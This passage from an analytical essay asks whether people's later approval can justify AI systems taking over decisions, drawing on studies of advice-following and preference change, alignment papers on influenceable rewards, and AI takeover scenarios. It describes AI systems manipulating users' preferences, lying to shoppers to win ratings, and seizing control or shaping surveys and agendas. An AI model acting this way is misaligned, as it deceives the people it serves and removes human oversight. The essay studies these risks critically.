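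*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. About 95% of participants took part in the follow-up, so dropout is a much smaller problem than in the hospital studies.

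People who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a 5-point scale than people who had not. But the difference was just as large in the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, and by then people who had discussed a personal problem were no better off than the control group. Good ratings from people who acted on advice are therefore weak evidence that it helped with their problem. They may be right that they felt better, since well-being improved more among those who followed advice in both groups. But people who were already ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

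Approval can also grow with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. Over the five days, participants rated the AI as more useful and more competent and became more willing to take its advice, although they did not find its replies any more appropriate. After the last session, the researchers asked participants how much they regretted what they had shared or decided. Regret did not differ significantly between those whose AI had personal details about them and those whose AI did not. Because everyone in the trial used an AI, the results can't show whether relying on one led to more regret than deciding alone.

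### When answers change anyway

People's judgments also vary when no AI has influenced them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

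Suppose Mara's opinion of the handover departs from her usual view 20% of the time, at random. The chance that two interviews would give different answers is then

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%,

even if her usual view never changes. A single interview would report that view 80% of the time, and the majority answer from three interviews would report it about 90% of the time. Repeating the question only removes random variation, though. If the handover has changed her usual view, three interviews will just report the changed view more reliably.

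Some of the changes did not look random. The 147 people with the steadiest answers came to rely more on whichever factor they considered most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would give their later answers more weight, or they may have got tired, which would favour their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues think researchers can't tell which from the choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons. That would help, but such reasons can be unreliable too, as with the participants who defended photographs they had never chosen.

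Unsteady answers are also harder to predict. AI models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady people than for the steadiest. An AI that acts on Mara's expected approval would therefore tend to do worst when she is undecided. The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions over a few days, so years of real decisions could change Mara's answers much more.

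### The missing study

The longest of these studies lasted three weeks, and none followed people who had handed over a whole area of their lives. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about which everyday tasks they would let AI agents do. It used hypothetical scenarios and calls for research on whether people keep the same limits after an agent has succeeded or failed. It asked for comments only from people at least somewhat willing to involve AI, so it doesn't show why others refused.

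A better study could recruit people who already want an AI to run their household budget, start half of them at once and ask the rest to wait six months. Researchers would interview both groups several times, including anyone who quit, and compare their debts and free time as well as their opinions. This would be an imperfect test of Howard's comparison of futures, because people on a waiting list know they will get the AI soon. They may be less likely to come to accept managing their own money than people whom an AI had permanently refused.

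## Can an AI be trained or instructed to seek later endorsement?

Developers have to decide what an assistant should aim for before anyone has studied long handovers of decisions. They could train it to do whatever its users will later approve of, or write that aim into its instructions. Training for approval is risky because the assistant learns whatever behaviour raises its score, and changing what a person approves of is sometimes easier than serving her well.

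### When the AI can change the preferences it serves

Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which of her preferences the assistant should serve.

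In the second version of the story, a developer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits, so it ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

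Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed *reward function*, a rule that scores whatever the AI does. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in a model they call a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*. It has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of states of the person, θ, covering preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the AI
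- a set of actions the AI can take, a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next s and the next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action
- a reward function R_θ for each state of the person.

The AI's action can change the person who scores it. If no way of behaving is best according to every set of preferences θ the person could come to have, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to choose which preferences count.

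In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would score the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who would score each later exposure at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him scores higher than doing nothing. If the AI uses only his final preferences, one exposure is enough for converting him to score higher, because the converted Bob approves even of the exposure that converted him.

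Judging by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had started as a believer, the same rule would make the AI keep him one, and convert him again if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that serves the preferences Charlie had when he began. It would encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he endorsed then, even if he was about to question them. Alice's assistant would keep refusing her fast food after she had recovered, or after she had thought it over and changed her mind.

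Having an AI serve a person's initial preferences doesn't even reliably prevent it from influencing them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him in it.

### Eight ways to judge Mara's request

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an AI should optimise. These notions imply different responses to Mara's request, even if we know exactly how she would feel. Suppose, as before, that she now rates the handover 6 and keeping control 4. After a handover, she would rate the handover 5 and keeping control 4. After a refusal, she would rate the handover 2 and keeping control 9. For the table, we assume that all the scores share a scale and that declining counts as doing nothing.

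| Preferences that count | Answer to Mara's request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: hers when she asks | Agree, 6 against 4 | Can lock in old preferences |
| Final: hers at the end | Decline, 9 against 5 | Rewards any influence that leaves her more satisfied |
| Real-time: hers at each moment | Decline, unless her present preferences last for more than two thirds of the period | Rewards influence that pays off later |
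| Myopic: hers now, for the next step only | Agree, 6 against 4 | Ignores the future, and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts: those she would have had without the AI | Decline, unless her present preferences last for more than seven ninths of the period | Gives up on helping her values improve |
| Constrained: hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Decline | May leave the AI little to do |
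| Privileged: a set the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD: all those she could come to have | Decline | May leave the AI little to do |

The seven-ninths figure comes from judging both options by the preferences Mara would have after a refusal. If her present preferences last for a share w of the period, agreeing scores 6w + 2(1 − w) and declining scores 4w + 9(1 − w). The two scores are equal when w = 7/9.

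Under *ParetoUD*, which Carroll and colleagues propose, an AI may act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the options that pass this test, the AI chooses one that no other option beats by some of those preferences without being worse by others. The handover fails the test because Mara, if she had kept control, would rate the handover 2 and keeping control 9.

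This automatically counts declining as safe, even when the AI overrides Mara by declining for her own good. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only behaviour that passes, and that inaction can be hard to define in practice. Their model also has no direct way to represent preferences about being influenced. For example, Mara might accept that she could later dislike the handover, but object strongly to the AI talking her into liking it.

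Final preferences favour declining, but this does not protect her if the AI can also agree and spend the first year persuading her that she was right to ask. She would then rate the handover 10. Under final preferences the AI should agree and persuade her, since 10 is more than 9, even if her finances and free time were no better than after an ordinary handover.

Carroll and colleagues think that a common training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), resembles judging by final preferences. People compare an AI's replies, and training makes replies like the ones they prefer more likely. Because they choose after reading the replies, flattery or a confident tone may already have affected their judgment.

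Making an AI plan fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help. It prevents slow kinds of influence. Under real-time scoring, for example, showing Bob the conspiracy theories is the best-scoring choice only if the AI counts at least three rounds. But clickbait raises the score in one step, and an AI has to plan further ahead to account for the resulting loss of users' trust.

We also can't tell from the model whether a change is welcome. If the AI were giving a reluctant child reading lessons, the scores could be the same as in Bob's case, yet most people would want the lessons to continue. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general solution. They are cautiously optimistic, though, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences change.

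### Limiting how far she may reject the path

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the same model and treat later endorsement as a limit on what an AI may do. The AI tries to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the whole path from the start to a time T, including what the AI did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed. θ_T represents her preferences at T. D measures how dissatisfied she is with the path, judged by those preferences, and is high if she would prefer a readily available revision. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

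Suppose D is the number of points by which Mara would score the other arrangement higher, or 0 if she wouldn't. With the scores above, D is 0 after a handover and 0 after a refusal, so both satisfy the constraint even if the designer tolerates no dissatisfaction. The year of persuasion would also satisfy it. If Mara would later give the handover 4 and keeping control 6, the constraint would exclude agreeing for any ε below 2. So it can rule out an option she would regret, but it can't settle a self-validating choice.

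Kanwal and Tran fix T for simplicity, and mention that a designer could require endorsement over a longer window. An AI whose user starts to regret the arrangement the day after T would fail this requirement, but the longer window would make no difference if Mara approved throughout.

The phrase "readily available" causes another problem. If the AI makes it very hard for Mara to take back control, a path on which she does so may no longer count as readily available, and her measured dissatisfaction could fall. Kanwal and Tran do not specify which parts of the path count as revisable. A designer could fix the problem by counting the options Mara had at the start.

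Their four other constraints restrict how the AI may bring her approval about:

- *Inner coherence*. The AI may not create too much conflict among her immediate wants, practical goals, sense of who she is and deeper values.
- *Bounded influence*. It may not move her preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*. It may not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences, for example by exaggerating how badly she manages money.
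- *Empowerment under uncertainty*. The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. This favours a handover she can end.

Bounded influence does most to address self-validation, because an AI can exceed the limit even if the person is delighted with the result. Suppose that Mara's regard for her independence would stay at 8 out of 10 without the AI, but would fall by a point a year for four years after a handover. The yearly gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points add up to 10. If the designer had limited the total to 8, the AI could not agree to the handover, however much Mara would like the result.

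Kanwal and Tran also cap the gap at each step, which they say limits how fast preferences change. But the cap as written applies to the size of the gap, so a sudden jump that stayed under it could pass. Limiting speed would require comparing each gap with the one before.

The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is Mara's life without the AI, a refusal doesn't count toward the limit at all, even though it would raise her rating of keeping control from 4 to 9. If the baseline is her life with a trustworthy human manager, a handover might count very little. Kanwal and Tran allow for different baselines, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational AI. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

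They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes it, so an AI following it would probably often do nothing. Their own proposal, which they describe as a sketch, lets the AI do more, but only because it leaves more for the designer to decide, including the baseline, the limits and how to measure dissatisfaction.

### What happens when the AI's picture of the user is out of date

*Constructive Alignment* concerns one person and one AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) extends the idea to a simulated population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values and updates it as they change. It also pulls the user back towards that model, because people who trust an assistant are influenced by it. Users also learn to adjust as circumstances change.

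A simplified version shows how this can hold people back. Leave out social influence and random changes, and suppose that the values best suited to the circumstances move by v at each step. The user closes a fraction w of the gap between her values and those values, and the assistant pulls her a fraction α of the way back to its model. The model itself closes a fraction λ of its gap with her current values. Once everything moves at the same speed, her values trail behind by

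v(1 + α/λ)/w.

If v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, she trails by 0.1 without the assistant. With the assistant, if α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, she trails by 0.3. She would trail by less if the assistant learned faster or had less influence.

Tomašev and colleagues also include a possible "trust trap". Users rely on an assistant when its model agrees with their values, so they may happily keep using it even when both no longer fit the world. Their continued use would then look like approval of an assistant that was holding them back. The researchers conclude that an assistant should adapt as its user changes, which counts against serving the user's initial preferences.

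The model assumes that there is a best set of values for any given circumstances, but that is what is in dispute when Mara's values change. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting social pressure can be right.

### Asking for ratings after people see the consequences

A more practical proposal is to change when people give feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates an AI's advice straight away is partly rating her prediction of how things will go, which the AI can make more favourable with false promises. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a model simulates what the user does next and what happens to her, and the evaluator sees this before giving feedback. The simulation doesn't depend on what the AI told the user about the outcome, so exaggerating doesn't improve the AI's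 rating, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

The main tests used shopping assistants. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, which only the assistant could check. During training, a larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings. As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose but their actual results got worse. In one example, the assistant falsely told a customer that two televisions met the 8K requirement, while an assistant trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did.

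Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use one of two assistants. Participants rated the conversation, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated the conversation again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers used returns to measure regret. *True utility* was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. If the product met the requirement, true utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

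| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, although one served people much better. This is good evidence that delaying feedback can correct an error about outcomes. If an AI told Mara that a handover would save her money, she might be pleased with the conversation but have less money a year later. Training with hindsight would penalise that advice.

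Training an AI to seek later endorsement would not correct for changed values. Liang and colleagues define utility using one fixed set of preferences for each user, and in the human study the researchers told participants what they needed. Suppose instead that an assistant persuades a customer that 8K resolution doesn't matter. She buys a cheaper television, learns that it isn't 8K, and remains happy with it. Her second rating would be high whether the assistant had given her sensible advice or pressured her until she changed her mind.

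Simulation offers one way round this. Mara could read a realistic account of five years under the handover and judge it today, before those years had changed her. But she would still be approving it in advance, though with better information, and she would miss anything she could learn only by living that way. If the simulation also predicted how the later Mara would rate her life, and the AI were trained on that rating, the AI would again have a reason to change her. Liang and colleagues say that longer and more complicated situations will need other forms of simulation, and five years of someone's life is much harder to simulate than buying a television.

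### Which changes of value are legitimate?

An AI could use later approval safely only if it could tell growth from manipulation. Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The argument, also made in Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, has three premises: people's values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change.

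For Ammann, the legitimacy of a change in values depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are better. One person comes to love jazz by going to concerts to find out what a friend hears in it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. A third watches many jazz videos because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them. Ammann's provisional test is how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The concertgoer passes and the cult member fails, while the third case is unclear.

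This test could distinguish Bob's conversion from a change he had sought out, even if the scores were the same. The result for Mara is mixed, because she chose the handover but can't stop what it does to her if it is permanent. The test also works poorly for changes that nobody directs, such as those that come with age or falling in love, which few people would call illegitimate.

The other half of Ammann's claim applies to an AI that tries to protect Mara from change. If the AI kept holding her to her original wishes after she had thought carefully and changed her mind, it would be blocking a legitimate change.

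In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish changes of this kind from corrections of mistakes. If Mara wants the handover only because she wrongly believes her debts are growing, an AI can consider what she would want if she knew the truth. But if she simply comes to care more about free time, her new preference is no better informed than the old one. They also doubt that weighing her past, present and future selves against each other would solve the problem, partly because this treats one person as a series of separate moments.

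They suggest training an assistant to meet a standard for good assistance, which society would have to agree on, rather than to satisfy its user's preferences. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether a reply is truthful or helpful, not whether they personally want it. A good assistant would admit when it doesn't know what someone values, help her make hard choices without claiming to know which option is best, and let her values change in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them.

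This is sensible, but most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "acceptable". It is also unclear how such an assistant should respond to Mara. It is supposed to respect her autonomy and not try to optimise her life, but she is using that autonomy to ask it to run her life.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about reliance

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic also uses it in training. It says that acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude is fine unless she has said she wants to improve her own skills, or Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her.

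The word "would" makes this an appeal to hypothetical approval. Claude doesn't have to wait for the person's verdict, which she may never give. Askell and colleagues come closer to appealing to actual approval in another passage, where they hope people will leave their conversations with Claude feeling better off and will feel that it has had a positive effect on their lives. They don't present this as a test of whether Claude acted well, and it would make a poor one, since some users gave high ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

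The constitution seems to favour agreeing to at least part of Mara's request. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to voice its concerns without being paternalistic. Mara has not said she wants to get better at managing money. But their examples of reliance are a piece of code and emotional support, much smaller matters than a permanent handover. Mara's right to make decisions about her own life may not include a right to hand all of them over permanently.

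Hypothetical approval has an advantage here if it depends on what Mara would think today after careful reflection, because Claude then can't make her reliance acceptable by getting her used to it. But the passage doesn't specify whether she would reflect with her present values or with those she would have after years of depending on Claude. If she used the later values, a handover that led her to approve of it would still count as acceptable.

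Hypothetical approval is also harder to check. Mara's regret a year later would disprove a prediction that she would be glad by then, but if Claude predicts that she would endorse the handover on reflection, it could dismiss her later complaints as insufficiently reflective. Treating those complaints as evidence against the prediction would be safer. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Before agreeing to the handover, Claude could ask Mara which changes in herself she would welcome, and which she would want it to warn her about even if she no longer minded them.

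## Would later approval of an AI takeover prove anything?

An AI could also take over decisions that neither its users nor its developer meant it to have. A *takeover* is a handover that goes further than anyone agreed to. It could happen to one person or to everyone, and people might later be glad of it. Three cases differ in what people agreed to:

- Mara's AI takes more than she offered, for instance by choosing her doctors.
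- A society gives up control step by step. Jan Kulveit and others described this in 2025 as *gradual disempowerment*. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises their argument, the economy, culture and governments could each drift away from what people want, until humans can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". People may have welcomed every step without choosing the result.
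- AI systems seize power that nobody offered them. This is what Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, means by a takeover.

Mara can probably recover by dismissing her AI, but a whole society may find it much harder to recover. Sharma and colleagues regard gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than anything they found in individual conversations, because people who lose their place in the economy and government have fewer ways to act on their values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, a large and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered and might well approve of its situation.

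### How much approval would tell us

Suppose a takeover is equally likely to have been good or bad, where "good" means that it left people better off than they would otherwise have been. The other figures here are invented too. After a good takeover, there is a 95% chance that most people later approve. After a bad one the chance is still 85%, because the AI influences what people know and want, and because people often come to like what they cannot undo. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a takeover was good, given that most people approve, is

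0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%.

If most people regret it instead, the probability is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 25%.

The result is very different if the judges are people the takeover did not affect, who would approve of 90% of good takeovers and 20% of bad ones.

| Who judges | Chance the takeover was good, if they approve | Chance the takeover was good, if they regret it |
|---|---|---|
| People living under the AI | 53% | 25% |
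| People it did not affect | 82% | 11% |

Among the people living under the AI, regret is stronger evidence than approval about whether the takeover was good. On average they would approve nine times in ten, so learning that they approve changes little. Regret is rarer, and it is three times as likely after a bad takeover as after a good one. If it were equally common after both, as it might be if some people resent any change of rulers, it would not be evidence either way.

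Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026) predicts that people would approve after a bad takeover too. It says losing control "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why giving the future to AI is right. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas might spread partly because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and it is a relief to believe that AI replacing humanity would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. These are predictions, not measurements, but if they are correct, the 85% is too low. If it were 95%, approval would tell us nothing.

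Approval from eight billion people may be little better evidence than approval from Mara alone, because people who get their news, schooling and advice from the same AI will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgments were independent, many approvals would be strong evidence. Suppose each person were 95% likely to approve of a good takeover and 85% likely to approve of a bad one. Ten approvals in a row would then raise the probability that the takeover was good from 50% to 75%, and a hundred would raise it above 99.9%. The exact share who approve could be more informative, since 85% approval would suggest a bad takeover and 95% a good one. But somebody would have to know beforehand which share to expect in each case, and there are no past takeovers to learn from.

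Unaffected judges are also hardest to find where they matter most. Mara may have a sister who uses no AI and can look over her accounts. A country that has handed control to an AI may have neighbours that have not. After a worldwide takeover, no outsiders are left, and the closest substitute is what people said beforehand.

### People who cannot answer

Suppose a takeover kills 300 people out of 1,000, and 630 of the 700 survivors later approve. A survey of the survivors would show 90% approval. If everyone who died would have disapproved, approval across the original population would be only 63%.

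In the extreme case, a takeover leads to human extinction and nobody is left to regret it. Bales points out that losing control of civilisation could make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity continues now make many of the decisions that affect its survival. Even if a survey fifty years after a takeover found that most people approved of it, their approval would therefore be little evidence that humanity would survive another fifty years.

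Kulveit illustrates the problem of missing judges with a prophecy from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy now. Ideas have always spread through living people, so those that destroy their believers tend to die out. But if AIs could pass ideas to one another, a flattering account of a disastrous takeover could keep spreading after the people harmed by the takeover were gone.

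One reader objected that more than nine million Xhosa are alive today, which makes them an odd example in an argument about extinction. But this makes the example more useful for judging takeovers, because enough people survived to reject the prophecy. Another reader pointed out that ideas that don't depend on human survival need not be hostile to it. That seems right, but indifference alone would remove the correction that Kulveit describes.

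The takeover prevented some people from being born. It also changed who met whom, so other people exist only because of it. They and their parents have the same reason to be glad of the takeover that the young mother in Harman's example has to be glad of her choice.

Approval can also rise without anyone changing their mind, because people born after the takeover have never lived any other way. Suppose 60% of those who remember life before the takeover approve, and 95% of those born after it. As the older group dies, overall approval rises from 60% to about 78% when half the population was born later, and finally to 95%. A newspaper could wrongly report that people have gradually changed their minds about the AI.

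Another possibility, raised by a reader of Kulveit's essay, is that some of the judges are not conscious. The reader imagines AI persuading everyone to copy their minds into computers, where the copies run without the internal processing that was supposed to make them conscious. If the copies still answered surveys, they might say they were delighted.

### When the AI runs the survey

After a takeover, the AI might be the only party able to ask everyone what they think. A much milder version of this has already happened. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users, and Claude then classified their answers and picked out quotations for people to review. Asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they hoped for, 81% said yes. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who already found AI valuable,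 and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns. It also published many complaints, and about 22% of those interviewed worried about losing autonomy.

Suppose that after a takeover the AI always reports approval when most people approve, but also reports approval half the time when most people regret the takeover. With the earlier figures for people living under the AI, a report of approval now raises the probability that the takeover was good to only 51%. A report of regret still lowers it to 25%, because this AI reports regret only when most people feel it. Suppressing some complaints therefore makes the AI's reports of approval weaker evidence, but doesn't weaken its reports of regret.

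People may also give favourable answers without any pressure. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living under a much more powerful AI would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats work to please their owners. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that a slave who expects to be punished for displeasing the master will tend to do what the master wants, so the master controls the slave without having to step in. A survey could therefore find high approval even if the AI had never punished a critic.

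Even sincere approval can depend on what people are able to see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes *agenda control*, in which humans keep voting but an AI decides which options reach them. They may be pleased with the best option on the list and never learn what the AI left out. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people will tend to trust AI most in fields too complicated for them to check, because its decisions there look objective and nobody can find the errors. If so, approval would be highest in the fields where it is the weakest evidence that the AI decides well.

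Boudreaux would rather measure how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These measures do not depend on whether people like the arrangement. They still need interpreting, since a low override rate may just mean that the AI's recommendations are good.

### If a contented population is most of what matters

Suppose that three centuries after a takeover, people are healthy, busy and fond of one another, and nearly all of them are glad that an AI is in charge. According to *hedonism*, a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, so these lives may be going very well. According to *preference theories*, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and these people want the AI in charge. On either view, their contentment is a large part of what would make the takeover good, and the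 fact that the AI produced it matters much less.

It can also be condescending to distrust people who later approve of the takeover. Barnes's warning against dismissing disabled people's testimony as mere adaptation applies to them too. They might add that schools in democracies teach children to value democracy, and that few of us think this makes our own approval of it worthless.

Human rule is not always better than AI rule. Bales leaves open whether losing control is sometimes desirable, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from citizens losing democratic control. If an AI overthrew the dictator, people who had lived under both could compare them. Any relief they felt would be much better evidence than the approval of people who had known only the AI, but it would not show that the AI was better than a democracy.

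An approval survey would not be enough to tell hedonists or preference theorists whether the takeover was good. A happy population might have been happier still if humans had stayed in control, and anyone the takeover killed lost whatever happiness they would have had. People can also resent the AI but be happy because of their gardens and friends, or admire the AI but be lonely. A hedonist would learn more by asking people about their mood, health and friendships than by asking whether they approve of the takeover.

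### What contentment would leave out

For people who think consent matters, a takeover affecting billions of people raises a problem that Mara's case does not. On Chwang's theory, a person who consents afterwards gives up their own claim. If 90% of eight billion people approve, the other 800 million have given up no claim. Democracies impose decisions on minorities too, but people who lose an election got to vote and can try to win the next one. After a takeover that nobody requested, the minority has had no vote, and the majority cannot consent on its behalf.

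Sparrow's objection is about self-government and would apply even if everyone approved of the takeover. It relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that being free means not being *dominated*. One party dominates another if it can interfere in their choices without having to follow their interests as they see them, even if it never does so. A benevolent dictator therefore dominates people even if he leaves them alone, and Sparrow thinks that a friendly superintelligent AI would too.

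On this view, people's approval of the AI matters less than their ability to check its power if they stopped approving. Sparrow doubts that anyone could check a superintelligence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that Pettit requires citizens to share control over those in power, and that this is hard when the ruler is far more capable than they are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* is less demanding, and argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Sparrow would presumably ask who could restore that control if the AI took it away.

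Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that domination by the right kind of AI might not be so bad. By Sparrow's reasoning, we should also hope that God does not exist, since an all-powerful God could interfere in our lives and we could do nothing about it. Luck then imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that could act against human interests would stop them, but an AI that could not would let them go ahead. Luck prefers the AI that stops them, and concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom leaves room for interference when it is right, and parents already have this kind of power over their children.

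The example is persuasive about what a good AI should do. Like Husak's case of Billy's ice cream, it also suggests that an act can be right even if the people it restrains never approve. But Luck stipulates that the AI is right. People living under a real AI would have to find out whether it was right, and their approval would be poor evidence. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, so the disagreement is partly about how much freedom is worth giving up, and for what.

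Others believe that some things, such as understanding the world or directing one's own life, are good for people whether or not they want them. They can accept that people in the contented future are sincere and well informed, and still think those people lack something good. This view is the most open to the charge of condescension, and its defenders need a reason for calling those things good other than being used to them.

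### Which disagreements could more evidence settle?

Two people who disagree about a takeover may disagree about the facts, about what matters, or about both. We can find out which by asking whether they would still disagree if they had all the facts.

| Objection to relying on later approval | Could more evidence answer it? |
|---|---|
| People may be hiding what they think | Yes, if they can answer privately and without fear |
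| They might have been better off without the takeover | Partly, if a similar society kept control and can serve as a comparison |
| The dead cannot answer | Partly, since records may show how many died and why |
| Nobody consented beforehand | No, because both sides already accept this and disagree about how much it matters |
| People cannot remove the AI | Only in part, since evidence can show whether this is true but not how bad it is |
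| People lack something good that they do not miss | Only in part, since they must first agree on what is good |

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* discusses the political scientist Robert Dahl, who criticised *guardianship*, the idea that those who know best should rule. An AI might know far more than any human guardian could. Evidence of what the AI knows could answer Dahl's objection if he means that no guardian knows enough, but it is irrelevant if he means that people ought to govern themselves.

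Many people seem to object for the second reason. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 65.8% said an AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even assuming it decides more accurately than humans. One of the most widely accepted explanations was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it.

These respondents have an advantage over anyone asked after a takeover, since no ruling AI has shaped their views. But they were judging something they had never experienced, and some may not have fully believed the assumption about accuracy. If so, they object partly because they doubt the AI's accuracy, and a long record of good decisions might change their minds. Such a record would not sway those who did accept the assumption. If their grandchildren grew up under an AI and were happy for it to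 make the rules, the two generations would disagree about who ought to govern, and another approval survey would not show which was right.
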